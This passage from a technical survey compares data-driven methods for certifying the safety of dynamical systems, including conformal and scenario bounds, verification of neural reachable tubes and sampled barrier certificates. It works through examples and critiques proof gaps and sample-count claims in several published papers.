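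O'Sullivan and colleagues also argue in the other direction, using conformal prediction to bound the risk of a fully supported scenario program with d variables. They add the new scenario to the N old ones, solve the problem again, and score each scenario by the value of its constraint function at the new solution. If the new scenario violates the old solution, it must become one of the d support constraints of the enlarged problem, so it ranks among the top d of N + 1 scores. If it satisfies the old solution, the solution does not change, and the d existing support constraints score at least as high as the new scenario. Exchangeability then gives the earlier bound of d/(N + 1) on the average risk. This argument bounds only the average, so the bound at confidence 1 − β still comes from the scenario theorem.

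Calafiore's March 2026 follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends this argument to programs that discard samples. A new scenario can violate the solution only if the algorithm, given that scenario as part of its sample, would either discard it or need it to determine the solution. If the algorithm discards r samples and needs at most ζ others, the average risk is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). For the earlier example with ten variables, ten discarded samples and N = 2,942, the bound is 20/2,943, or 0.68%. The argument does not require convexity, but it does require that removing any of the remaining samples leaves the solution unchanged, which is not true of every discarding rule. Calafiore presents the result as a new interpretation of a known bound on average risk and does not derive a new bound at confidence 1 − β.

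His other contribution is a rule for combining bounds. If the bound for each time step has its own risk and β, all the bounds hold together with a risk and a β no greater than the respective sums. The steps need not be independent. In his experiment, a linear model predicted a noisy nonlinear system four steps ahead, and he used 120 calibration runs to set the margin of error at each step. Calafiore kept the total risk at 22% but varied how it was divided among the steps. A simple planner then chose the largest constant input that kept the prediction, plus its margin, below a limit.

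| Risk allowed at steps 1 to 4 | Confidence | Average input chosen | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 93% | 0.35 | 1.7% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.25% |

Allowing less risk at the later steps made the planner more cautious, although the total risk allowed was the same. The runs left the predicted band about 6% of the time with either division of the risk. Most of the gap between 6% and 22% comes from the confidence requirement, because the average miss rates of the four steps add up to only 10/121, or 8.3%.

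Adding up the risks of individual steps takes many runs when the horizon is long. If the cart's verifier divided ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ equally among a hundred steps, it would need about 161,000 clean runs, which it could reuse for every step. If it instead gave each run a single score for its worst moment, it would need 1,146.

### Correcting learned reachable tubes

Conformal and scenario methods can both check a safe set that a neural network has learned. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies them to backward reachable tubes. When the target is a set of unsafe states, the tube contains every state from which the system will enter that set within the horizon, whatever the controller does. A value function V describes the tube. For a collision problem, V(x) is how close the system comes to a collision under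 the best possible control, with V(x) ≤ 0 meaning that a collision is unavoidable.

Computing V exactly requires solving a partial differential equation on a grid, which is impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach, an earlier tool by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a neural network to approximate V and derives a controller from it. The approximation has errors, so some states with a positive learned value may be unsafe. Lin and Bansal correct for this by accepting only states whose learned value is at least some level δ. They draw N random states from this set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the failures, k. They use k and N to calculate a bound ε on the unsafe share of the set at confidence 1 − β.

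Their main example has three vehicles that must not collide, with nine state variables in total. Their earlier method accepted only sets with no observed failures, so a few bad states could force δ up and remove a large part of the set. Allowing some failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. For one learned set, they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, which gives a safe share of at least 99.979% at 90% confidence.

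They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes to make it rank states more accurately. The retraining penalized overestimates of a state's safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. The table gives the volumes certified at ε ≤ 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles avoiding collision | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
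| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The gain was largest with no-go zones, where the original network did worst and no part of the original set met the requirement. Even at ε = 10⁻⁴, one certified state in 10,000 may be unsafe. These simulations have no noise, so the learned controller fails every time it starts from such a state.

Lin and Bansal derive their bound from both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, and later work found the same flaw in both proofs. The theorems require the verifier to fix the number of discarded samples, or the conformal miss rate, before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal set it to match the failures they observed. O'Sullivan and colleagues object to this in the scenario proof. Coppola and Mazo (2025) object to it in the conformal proof in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial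 Proportion Confidence Intervals*, and recommend an ordinary binomial interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, instead.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, correct the conformal proof by dividing β equally among all N + 1 possible failure counts. For 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples at β = 10⁻¹⁶, this would raise the bound only from about 0.0265% to 0.0280%. The increase is larger with less data. In their test on an oscillator with 1,500 samples, the average bound was 2.80% with the correction and 2.26% with the binomial interval.

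Lin and Bansal's numbers remain valid without the repair because their formula is exactly the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Suppose a fraction p of the set is unsafe. The bound increases with the number of failures, so it is below p only if that number is at or below a threshold that depends on p. The formula limits the probability of this to β. The set must be fixed before the verifier draws the samples. A verifier who tries 1,000 levels of δ and keeps the best should multiply β by 1,000, which raises a β of 10⁻¹⁶ to only 10⁻¹³. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of correction for another learned value function.

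With a single level δ for the whole state space, errors in one region can remove safe states everywhere else. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, start from a cautious set certified in advance and extend it while the system is running. Near the edge of that set, they simulate the learned controller from random states in a small ball and shrink the ball to exclude any failures. They repeat this with new samples until a batch has no failures. In simulated drone races with twelve state variables, the method improved the rate of safe overtaking. Their guarantee treats the last batch as a test of a ball fixed in advance, and they leave certifying the whole search to future work. If the search is limited to M batches, testing each at β/M would cover all of them.

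## Barrier certificates built from sampled data

Sampled runs can also replace the model that a barrier certificate normally requires. Two of the certificate's three conditions involve only the function B and the initial and unsafe sets, all of which the verifier knows. Only the third depends on the dynamics, because it compares B at a state with B at the next state. A verifier with a black box has no formula for the next state, but can put the system in a state, run it for one step and record the state it reaches.

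The verifier can then fit B so that the condition holds at every recorded state. What this implies about the states in between depends on what else the verifier knows. The fit may imply that the system is safe from every permitted starting state, that a random new run is probably safe, or only that most states are followed by a safe one. These claims are easy to confuse because researchers attach a confidence of 1 − β to all of them.

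### The barrier conditions as a scenario program

Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems*, wrote the conditions as an optimisation problem. The verifier draws N random states x₁, …, x_N from the whole state space and records the successor xᵢ⁺ of each. In the form that Rickard and colleagues give, lightly simplified, the verifier then minimises η subject to

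- B(x) ≤ γ + η for every x in the initial set,
- B(x) ≥ λ − η for every x in the unsafe set,
- γ + cT ≤ λ + η, with c ≥ 0,
- B(xᵢ⁺) ≤ B(xᵢ) + c + η for every sampled state xᵢ.

If η is negative, all the conditions hold with a margin. B starts below γ and rises by less than c per step, so it stays below λ for T steps, while B is above λ at every unsafe state. If B is a polynomial, the constraints are linear in its coefficients and in γ, λ, c and η, so the problem is a scenario program in which each sampled state contributes one constraint. The coefficients need fixed bounds, because otherwise doubling B would double the margin without providing any new information about the system.

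For the noise-free cart with B(x) = x² and states from −2.5 to 2.5, B is at most 0.04 at the start and at least 4 in the unsafe set, a gap of 3.96. The best η is about −0.038. It cannot be much lower because a cart on the line stays there and B does not change, so c must be at least as large as the margin. Over 100 steps, c = 0.038 adds up to 3.8, almost the whole gap. The margin is limited in this way for any system with an equilibrium, whatever function the verifier chooses, so a longer horizon leaves a smaller margin.

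### Extending the check to every state

The scenario theorem implies, with confidence 1 − β, that the fitted condition fails on at most a share ε of the states. To rule out failures on that share too, Nejati and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast h(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x) − c can change between neighbouring states.

Let η* be the optimal value, so that h is at most η* at every sampled state. Suppose that h were greater than η* + L·r at some untested state. Since h can fall by at most L·r over a distance r, it would be greater than η* at every state within r of that one. All of these states would break the fitted condition, so together they could have a probability of at most ε. Let κ(r) be the smallest probability of any ball of radius r centred on a state. If κ(r) is greater than ε, no such untested state can exist. It follows that h never exceeds η* + L·κ⁻¹(ε),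 where κ⁻¹(ε) is the radius at which the smallest ball has probability ε. The condition therefore holds at every state if

η* ≤ −L·κ⁻¹(ε).

The fitted margin must be at least as large as the largest change that could occur between samples. If it is, then with confidence 1 − β, the system stays safe for T steps from every permitted initial state, where β is the chance that the sampled states were unrepresentative. The risk ε appears in the proof but not in this guarantee.

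Rickard and colleagues print this condition without the minus sign. That must be a slip, because the printed version would accept functions that break the condition at the sampled states themselves. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to noisy systems in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*. The 2021 preprint of that paper requires the optimal value plus L·κ⁻¹(ε) to be at most zero, which agrees with the version above.

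For the cart, h(x) = −0.19x² − c changes fastest at the ends of the range, where its slope gives L = 0.95. A margin of 0.038 allows a gap of about 0.04. Only half of a ball centered at either end of the range lies within the permitted states, so a ball of radius 0.04 has a probability of at least 0.04/5, about 0.8%. With four fitted variables and β = 0.01, the rough rule for scenario programs gives about 2,100 samples. A horizon of 1,000 steps would cut the margin to a tenth and require about 21,000 samples.

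The number of samples required rises steeply with the number of state variables, because a small ball fills a rapidly shrinking share of the space. Salamati and colleagues give a formula for κ when the samples are uniform on a box, based on a ball centred at a corner. The table below applies it to a cube with sides of length 1, a gap of 0.01, ten fitted variables and β = 0.01. The last column gives the number of points in a regular grid that puts every state within 0.01 of a grid point.

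| State variables | Random samples | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,900 | 50 |
| 2 | 372,000 | 5,041 |
| 4 | 9.5 billion | 100 million |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹² |

Rickard and colleagues likewise state, in general terms, that the number of samples grows linearly with the number of fitted variables but exponentially with the dimension of the sampled space. The comparison with a grid shows that the guarantee can cover every state without random sampling. A verifier who knows L and can place a noise-free system in any state can use the grid, which needs fewer samples here and has no β. Random samples are useful when the verifier cannot choose the states.

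Both columns rely on the Lipschitz constant L, which is not given for a black box. L depends on the fitted function as well as on the dynamics, so the verifier needs a value that is valid for every B the program could return. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes such constants as difficult to compute. L is meant to account for the states between samples, so estimating it from the same samples can miss the same faults. Suppose a fault throws the cart off the track whenever its offset is between 0.199 and 0.2. A sample of 2,100 states misses this band about 65% of the time, and the estimated L is then the one for a cart without the fault. The verifier would wrongly report, with 99% confidence, that every start is safe.

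### Noisy systems and the disputed proofs

When the system is noisy, the verifier must bound the expected value of B at the next state. Salamati and colleagues use the c-martingale condition but scale B differently, so that it is at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most (1 + cT)/λ. The verifier chooses an acceptable failure probability ρ and adds the constraint that this bound is at most ρ.

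Since the noise distribution is unknown, the method draws several successors of each sampled state and uses their average in place of the expected value in the barrier condition. It also tightens the condition by a small amount δ to allow for error in the average. The resulting guarantee is that, with a stated confidence, the failure probability is at most ρ from every permitted starting state. The failure probability is taken over the noise in future runs, and the confidence over the draw of the data. This is stronger than a PAC guarantee with the same numbers, which treats the starting state as random too.

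Salamati and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to choose the number of successors. The probability that an average over n successors is off by more than δ is at most M/(δ²n), where M bounds the variance of B at the next state. Keeping this probability at or below β′ requires n ≥ M/(δ²β′). For the noisy cart with B(x) = x⁴/16, M is about 0.022 if the offset stays below 2. An error of δ = 0.0001 per step adds 0.01 to the failure bound over a hundred steps, nearly as much as the 0.013 obtained from the model. With β′ = 0.01, the formula requires about 220 million successors for each sampled state. The verifier also needs to know M. For additive noise, Salamati and colleagues derive it from limits on the dynamics and the moments of the noise.

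Wu and colleagues object that this use of Chebyshev's inequality "requires additional justification". The inequality applies to one state and one function chosen before the successors are drawn, but the proof applies it to all the sampled states at once and to a function that the optimiser chose using the data. With 2,000 sampled states and β′ = 0.01, the inequality permits an average of 20 states to have errors greater than δ, while the proof needs all 2,000 to be accurate. The optimiser also tends to choose functions whose averages happen to be too low. If 1,000 unsuitable functions each had a 1% chance of looking suitable, about ten would pass, and the optimiser could choose one of them.

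The objection identifies a gap in the proof but doesn't give a system for which the method gave a wrong answer. A verifier could close the gap by fitting B to one batch of successors and then testing it on a fresh batch from the same states. Because B is then fixed before the test, the verifier can divide β′ equally among the N states. Under Chebyshev's inequality, this requires N times as many successors per state. If B is bounded, the verifier can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, and the increase depends on the logarithm of N. The approach is therefore still usable, but the published sample sizes may be too small.

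Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to *Data-Driven yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, by Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025). They argue that the paper's guarantee uses the same β at several stages of inference without dividing it among them. If an analysis depended on 1,000 independent estimates, each correct with a probability of exactly 99%, all of them would be correct only about four times in 100,000. Dividing β among the estimates fixes this and usually requires few extra samples, as it did for the 1,000 sampled strategies in statistical model checking. Wu and colleagues suggest confidence sequences as another way to control the overall error.

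Wu and colleagues also correct a theorem in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, a 2020 paper that two of them co-wrote. The theorem makes a nested claim about starting states and times, and its proof applies the scenario approach once to each. But both steps use the same sampled times, so the data in the second step are not independent of the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the guarantee, and they use fresh samples for the inner claim in their own proofs.

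### Certificates fitted to whole trajectories

Rickard and colleagues sample N complete trajectories from random starting states and fit a neural network B to them. They avoid the Lipschitz constant by bounding the probability that B's conditions fail on a new trajectory. This also bounds the probability that the system fails, so the method can be used even if some starting states are unsafe.

The network B must be at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. These requirements do not involve the dynamics, so Rickard and colleagues check them on a dense set of points without running the system. In each step of a trajectory, B must rise by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set, so T steps cannot raise B from an initial value to an unsafe one.

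A single large rise in B can break the condition even if the trajectory stays safe. With B(x) = x² − 1 and T = 100, B can rise by at most 0.0396 per step for the cart. From an offset of 0.3, an ordinary jolt of 0.1 takes the cart to 0.37 and raises B by 0.047, so nearly every noisy run breaks the condition. A function that stays flat up to an offset of 1.2 and then rises would avoid this, because hardly any runs go that far. A neural network can fit this shape more easily than a low-degree polynomial can.

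To get a useful risk bound for a network, the verifier needs a small compression set. Searching through all subsets of the trajectories for one would take far too long. Rickard and colleagues instead build the set during training:

1. Start with a fixed initial network and an empty compression set. Train the network on the initial and unsafe sets alone until it has the right sign on both.
2. Calculate the loss of every trajectory, a measure of how badly it breaks the condition. Select those whose loss is at least as high as that of the worst trajectory in the compression set.
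3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each selected trajectory, which determines how training on it would change the weights. Compare these gradients with the gradient for the worst trajectory in the compression set.
4. If they all point in broadly the same direction as that gradient, use it to update the weights. The compression set does not change.
5. If one of them is at a right angle to it or points the other way, update the weights with that trajectory's gradient instead, and add the trajectory to the compression set.
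6. Repeat from step 2 until the worst loss stops improving by more than a chosen tolerance.

The compression set therefore never includes trajectories that would only have pushed the weights in a direction already covered. Rickard and colleagues prove that training on the compression set alone returns the same network, and that the algorithm has the preference property that compression theory requires. The initial network must not depend on the data, or a verifier could not reproduce the result from the compression set.

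If some trajectories still break the condition when training stops, an outer procedure removes the whole compression set from the data and trains again on the remaining trajectories. It repeats this until no remaining trajectory breaks the condition. All the removed trajectories count towards the final compression set. With 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, the compression bound gives a risk of at most 3.5% for a set of 10, but 16% for a set of 100. A difficult fitting problem therefore leads to a weak guarantee, even if the system is safe.

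Rickard and colleagues conjecture that the training steps reduce the loss, but they have not proved that training reaches even a local optimum. The guarantee does not depend on this, because poor training produces a larger compression set or a certificate that fails on the data, and the verifier can detect both. The bound also does not depend directly on the number of state variables, unlike those in the table above.

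A verifier who wants only a failure probability can get one more easily by counting unsafe runs, which requires no network or compression set. If all 1,000 runs are safe, the zero-failure bound is 1.14%. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the certificate is useful in itself, particularly as a step towards designing controllers. The certificate also gives a region that most runs will not leave within T steps, consisting of the states where B is below its lowest value on the unsafe set. However, it does not prove that any particular start is safe, because the starts on which it fails could be anywhere in the initial set.

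### Claims about one step from most states

Wu and colleagues also do not use a Lipschitz constant, but they sample single steps. Their certificate h is non-negative on the safe set and has a fixed negative value outside it. They fit h so that its value at the next state is at least a fixed fraction of its value at the current one. If this holds at a safe state, h is also non-negative at the next state, so that state is safe too.

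In their simplest procedure, the verifier draws random safe states, observes one successor of each, and fits h by linear programming. The scenario approach bounds the probability α that a random state and a random disturbance together break the condition. By Markov's inequality, if more than 5% of states each had a failure probability above 5%, α would be greater than 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So if α is at most 0.0025, at least 95% of states have at least a 95% chance of being followed by a safe state. For a system with two state variables, establishing this bound with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ takes 15,053 samples.

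The certificate adds nothing to this result. If all of its coefficients are zero, h is zero on the safe set, and the condition holds whenever the successor is safe. If a successor is unsafe, no coefficients can satisfy the condition there. The program therefore succeeds exactly when every sampled successor is safe, which the verifier could check directly. The direct check needs only 5,520 samples, all with safe successors, to support the same claim, because it involves no fitted variables.

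Counting also scales better with the number of state variables. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the number of coefficients doubles with each extra state variable, and the sample size rises from 15,053 for two variables to 114,253 for seven. They state that the sample size does not depend on the number of state variables, which is true for a fixed number of coefficients. Their third procedure makes better use of the certificate by fitting a function whose value varies from state to state. This gives a separate lower bound on the chance of staying safe from each state, which a single count cannot do.

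The companion paper on invariant sets also uses the certificate to find a region that the system tends not to leave. If the system sometimes leaves the full safe set, the program searches for a smaller region where h is non-negative. With confidence 1 − β, the share of that region from which the system leaves it at the next step is at most α divided by the region's share of the safe set. For α = 0.001 and a region that covers half the safe set, this means at least 99.8% of the region's states have a successor inside it. Wu and colleagues accept less than 100% because the system could never leave a region where every state has a successor inside it, and they consider this too strong a claim for a black box.

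But even a few exceptions break the induction that a barrier certificate depends on. Suppose a system has safe states between −1 and 1 and follows x(k+1) = 0.9x(k), except that any state within 0.0005 of zero jumps to 2. Under a uniform distribution, 99.95% of the safe states have a safe successor, but every trajectory shrinks towards zero until it enters the faulty band, and then leaves the safe set. Even a run that starts at 1 enters the band at step 73 and is unsafe at step 74.

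Narrowing the band changes little. If it were ten times narrower, 99.995% of states would pass, and the slowest trajectory would last only until step 95. A test with 15,053 samples would miss this narrower band 47% of the time.

Wu and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their guarantee is meant to be reapplied at each step while the system is running. They describe the distribution of sampled states as a fixed measure of how much of the safe set consists of states from which the next step is safe, not as a prediction of where the system will be. They say that the current state is likely to be one of these states at any time, but that this does not guarantee that every trajectory is safe.

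The reply is sound as long as nobody reads "likely" as a probability about the running system. In the example, the claim would still be true of 99.95% of the safe set at step 73, but the dynamics would have taken the system into the other 0.05%. A claim about volume cannot be used to tell whether the current state is one of the exceptions.

A verifier can add up one-step claims to cover a whole run if they know that the system does not concentrate in small regions. If the noisy cart starts uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, its offset is never more than about ten times as likely to fall in a given small interval as a uniform draw from −2 to 2. So the chance of leaving the safe set is at most about 10α at any one step and at most about 1,000α over 100 steps. Limiting the total to 1% requires α = 10⁻⁵, or about 1.15 million clean samples at β = 10⁻⁵. Sampling whole runs gives the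 same 1% bound after 1,146 clean runs, or about 115,000 steps, and requires no limit on how much the system concentrates. One-step sampling is therefore a poor way to support a claim about whole trajectories if the verifier can observe complete runs.

### One trajectory and a known structure

All of these methods require many independent samples, but a verifier who knows the form of the dynamics may need only one trajectory. Samari and colleagues treat this structural knowledge as a separate basis for guarantees, alongside statistics and Lipschitz continuity.

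Suppose the verifier knows that a noise-free system has the form x(k+1) = ax(k) + bx(k)³, and records the states 1, 0.8 and 0.6688. The first step gives a + b = 0.8 and the second gives 0.8a + 0.512b = 0.6688, so a = 0.9 and b = −0.1. With B(x) = x², the change in one step is x²((0.9 − 0.1x²)² − 1), which is never positive while |x| is below about 4.36. If the initial and unsafe sets are the same as the cart's, this proves that the system is safe for all time. The proof covers every start between −0.2 and 0.2, even though the recorded states all lie between 0.6 and 1. The proof has no ε or β because it does not depend on a random draw.

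The same calculation works for polynomials in several variables. The verifier lists every term that could appear and solves a system of linear equations for the coefficients. A cubic polynomial in ten variables has 285 terms apart from the constant, so a recording needs at least 285 steps to determine all the coefficients. The Lipschitz method needs billions of samples for only four variables. The recording must also be varied enough to separate the terms. If the cart has already settled on the line, every term is zero, so further recording gives no information about the coefficients.

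Samari and colleagues distinguish indirect methods, which identify a model before verifying it, from direct methods, which put the recorded data straight into the conditions on the certificate. They point out that the error of an identified model is hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. A direct method avoids the separate model, but a guarantee that rests on an assumed form still depends on that form being right. Recording further steps can partly check the form. The formula above predicts 0.572 as the next state, so a different observation would refute it, but this check would miss a fault that acts only in a region the recording doesn't cover.

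Bounded noise leaves a range of possible coefficients, and the certificate has to work for all of them. Suppose the verifier knows that the cart follows x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k), with jolts of at most 0.19. An observed step from 1 to 0.95 shows that a is between 0.76 and 1.14. A step from 1.5 to 1.25 lowers the upper limit to 0.96. This is not enough to prove safety, because with a = 0.96 a series of jolts in one direction could push the cart past 2. The upper limit has to fall to 0.905. Since the true value is 0.9, the recording must include a jolt of nearly the largest possible size at a large offset. A typical recording might have to be very long to include one.

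Other kinds of structure can require even less data. In a monotone system with one state variable, a higher state always leads to a next state at least as high. If a noise-free cart is monotone and the verifier sees it move from 0.2 to 0.18 and from −0.2 to −0.18, every start in between must lead to an offset between −0.18 and 0.18. These two observations therefore prove that the cart always stays within its initial range and is safe. Monotonicity rules out the fault between 0.199 and 0.2 if the fault throws the cart past 0.2 while a start just above that band does not. However, a verifier who only assumed monotonicity would have no evidence against the fault.

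When the jolts are normally distributed, any value of a could have produced any recording, given sufficiently unlikely jolts. So even if the linear form is correct, the verifier can only give a range for a at some confidence 1 − β.

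## The methods measured on the same systems

A certificate fitted to recorded trajectories and a count of unsafe trajectories can both bound the risk of failure from the same data. Running both on one system shows the disadvantages of using the certificate. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) made this comparison in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint, with 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵. They averaged the results over five independent sets of trajectories.

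### The price of a certificate

Their main test system has two state variables, and its state spirals slowly towards the origin over 100 steps. The certificate is a neural network with 51 adjustable parameters. They fitted one network for safety, one for reaching a goal region in time, and one for both. They then enlarged the unsafe set until about 1% of runs entered it, and also tested a system with eight state variables.

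| System and property | Risk bound with certificate | Time | Risk bound from direct check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, safety | 0.052 | 7,924 s | 0.018 | 7 s |
| Two variables, reaching a goal | 0.026 | 16,597 s | 0.018 | 2.5 s |
| Two variables, both | 0.037 | 20,120 s | 0.018 | 7 s |
| Two variables, partly unsafe | 0.388 | 17,971 s | 0.042 | 3.2 s |
| Eight variables, safety | 0.019 | 0.27 s | 0.018 | 2.3 s |

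The direct bounds in the table are looser than necessary because the journal version solves the binomial equation with β/1,000 instead of β. As with Lin and Bansal's formula, the ordinary binomial bound does not need this correction. The ordinary bound gives 0.011 for no failures in 1,000 runs and about 0.032 for eleven. In the preprint, Rickard and colleagues used the ordinary bound and tabulated 0.011, but their text gives 0.01825, the value obtained with β/1,000.

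For safety on the two-variable system, the certificate therefore raises the risk bound from 0.011 to 0.052 and takes over two hours instead of seven seconds. A tester could get a bound of 0.052 from only 216 runs without a violation. The certificate's true risk seems to be lower than its bound, because Rickard and colleagues found no new trajectory that broke its conditions. The bound is loose because of the compression set, which by their formula must have contained about 20 trajectories.

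The certificate's bound is much looser on the partly unsafe system. It is 38.8%, although only about 1.1% of fresh runs entered the unsafe set, and 24 runs with no violations would support the same bound. By the same formula, the compression set contained about 300 of the 1,000 trajectories. Because the algorithm discards whole compression sets, it threw out many safe runs along with the unsafe ones. It still produced a function that separates the initial set from the unsafe set, although no certificate can be valid for all trajectories of this system.

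On the eight-variable system, the certificate has almost no disadvantage. Its bound corresponds to a compression set of one or two trajectories, and computing it took less time than the direct check. Rickard and colleagues think that the initial and unsafe sets are probably easy to separate here, whereas runs of the two-variable system move towards the unsafe set before turning away. The result supports their claim that difficulty matters more than the number of state variables, but one easy example cannot show how the method would perform on a hard eight-dimensional problem.

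They also compared the two risk bounds for different numbers of trajectories and concluded that using a certificate raises the bound only marginally when there are enough trajectories. The difference between the bounds does become small, but their ratio may not. If the compression set stayed at 20 trajectories, a total of 10,000 trajectories would give a bound of about 0.5% with the certificate, more than four times the 0.12% without it.

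Both test systems are linear, and their equations are enough to prove that every run is safe, except where the unsafe set was deliberately enlarged. The systems are useful for checking the bounds because the right answer is known, but a verifier wouldn't need sampling for either of them. The comparison with direct checking is still fairly convincing, because its result is unfavorable to the method proposed in the same paper.

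### Certificates with a Lipschitz constant

Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with the Lipschitz-based method of Nejati and colleagues, which uses single transitions. They used a DC motor with two state variables as the test system, and took the system and its Lipschitz constants from Nejati and colleagues' paper.

| | Lipschitz-based certificate | Certificate from trajectories |
|---|---|---|
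| Data | 257,149 transitions | 1,000 trajectories |
| Computing time | 307 s | 1.4 s |
| Confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Guarantee | Every permitted start is safe | A random run has at most a 1% risk |

Rickard and colleagues call the savings in samples and time significant, but the ratio of 257 to 1 in samples is misleading because one trajectory contains many transitions. If each run lasted 100 steps, as on their main test system, the 1,000 trajectories would contain 100,000 transitions, and the ratio would fall to about 2.6. Which count matters depends on the equipment. Resetting a motor to 257,149 chosen states may be much harder than running it 1,000 times, while a simulator can do either easily.

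The computing times also depend heavily on the implementation. In the preprint, Rickard and colleagues reported 748.5 seconds for the Lipschitz-based method with the same number of samples, more than twice the figure in the journal version. Their own method took 0.9 seconds in the preprint and 1.4 seconds in the journal version.

More importantly, the extra data give a different guarantee. An operator who may start the motor in any permitted state, including the worst one, can rely on the Lipschitz-based result if the constants are right, but not on a 1% risk bound for a random start. An operator who can accept a 1% risk for a random start needs neither certificate, since 459 safe runs from random starts are enough at 99% confidence. If all 1,000 runs were safe, as the Lipschitz-based result implies, counting them would lower the risk bound to 0.46% at the same confidence.

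A second comparison used a nonlinear system with four state variables. Rickard and colleagues calculated that even 10¹⁹ samples would give the Lipschitz-based method a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰. Their method gave a risk bound of 0.02039 from 1,000 trajectories, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵.

This example is a less fair comparison than the motor example. At each step, the third state variable grows by 0.001√|x₁|, and the slope of a square root increases without limit near zero. If the state space includes x₁ = 0, a certificate that depends on the third variable generally has no valid Lipschitz constant there. Rickard and colleagues estimated the constants numerically, and an estimate from finitely many points is finite whether or not a valid constant exists. The example shows an advantage of their method, which needs no such constant, but it is weaker evidence of how many samples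 the rival method needs on systems that meet its assumptions.

### What counts as a sample

Comparing sample counts can be misleading even when two methods use the same kind of data and aim at the same guarantee. In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Salamati and Zamani try to reduce the number of samples that Lipschitz-based certificates need for noisy systems. They fit a certificate to a smaller sample of states, test it on fresh states, and start again with new samples if too many of the test states violate its conditions.

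The example is a pair of connected water tanks. Both levels start between 1.75 and 2.25 metres, and the system is unsafe if both are between 9 and 10 metres at any point within five steps. In the reported results, the new method needed 70,000 samples and 22 seconds, while the earlier approach needed 1,337,297 samples and two hours. The guarantee is that the system stays safe with a probability of at least 0.90, with a confidence of at least 0.9985.

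The figure of 70,000 covers only the states used for one fit. Each fit also needed 1,017,100 test states, and the procedure ran five times, so it used about 5.4 million states. That is four times as many as the earlier approach used, which would be a disadvantage for someone who has to collect the data from real tanks. The procedure can still save computing time, because checking a fixed certificate at a million states is much easier than solving an optimisation problem with a million constraints.

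The step from the sampled states to all states also has a problem. Salamati and Zamani take the gap between samples to be √ε, about 0.008 for their ε of 0.65 × 10⁻⁴. This ignores the size of the state space, a square with sides of 9 metres. If the samples are uniform, a ball centred at a corner needs a radius of about 0.08 metres to have probability ε. With their Lipschitz constant of 11.03, the fitted margin would have to be about 0.9, but it was 0.112. The published calculation therefore does not establish the guarantee, even if the Lipschitz constant is correct.

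The conclusion is still true and can be checked from the equations. Without noise, the first tank rises from 2.25 metres to at most 3.17 metres in five steps. The noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.02 metres, so reaching 9 metres would take a deviation more than 300 times that size. Counting would also work well here. For random starts, the same 459 clean runs (2,295 transitions) would bound the risk at 1%, which is lower than the 10% that the certificate was meant to guarantee, but the bound would not cover every start separately.

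### Proofs from equations and checks from samples

Wu and colleagues compared their sampled one-step certificates with certificates computed from the system's equations by sum-of-squares programming. A strict model-based certificate proves that no disturbance can ever take the system out of the safe set, whereas a sampled certificate shows only that at least 95% of safe states have at least a 95% chance of remaining in the safe set at the next step. The following results are for their simplest sampling procedure.

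| System | State variables | Proof from equations | Transitions sampled | Sampled check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Not found, 1.0 s | 15,053 | Passed, 0.2 s |
| 2 | 2 | Found, 1.3 s | 15,053 | Passed, 0.2 s |
| 3 | 3 | Found, 8.7 s | 18,253 | Passed, 0.3 s |
| 4 | 4 | Not found, 1.4 s | 24,653 | Passed, 0.3 s |
| 5 | 6 | Found, 17.7 s | 63,053 | Passed, 0.8 s |
| 6 | 2 | Not found, 1.0 s | 15,053 | Failed, 0.2 s |
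| 7 | 2 | No result given | 15,053 | Failed, 0.2 s |
| 8 | 4 | Not found, 3.9 s | 24,653 | Failed, 0.3 s |
| 9 | 7 | Not found, 2.4 s | 114,253 | Failed, 2.5 s |

On systems 2, 3 and 5, a verifier with the equations could get a proof covering every state, every disturbance and all time in less than 20 seconds. Sampling was a few seconds faster but supports only a weaker claim, so the proof is clearly better when the equations are available and the search succeeds.

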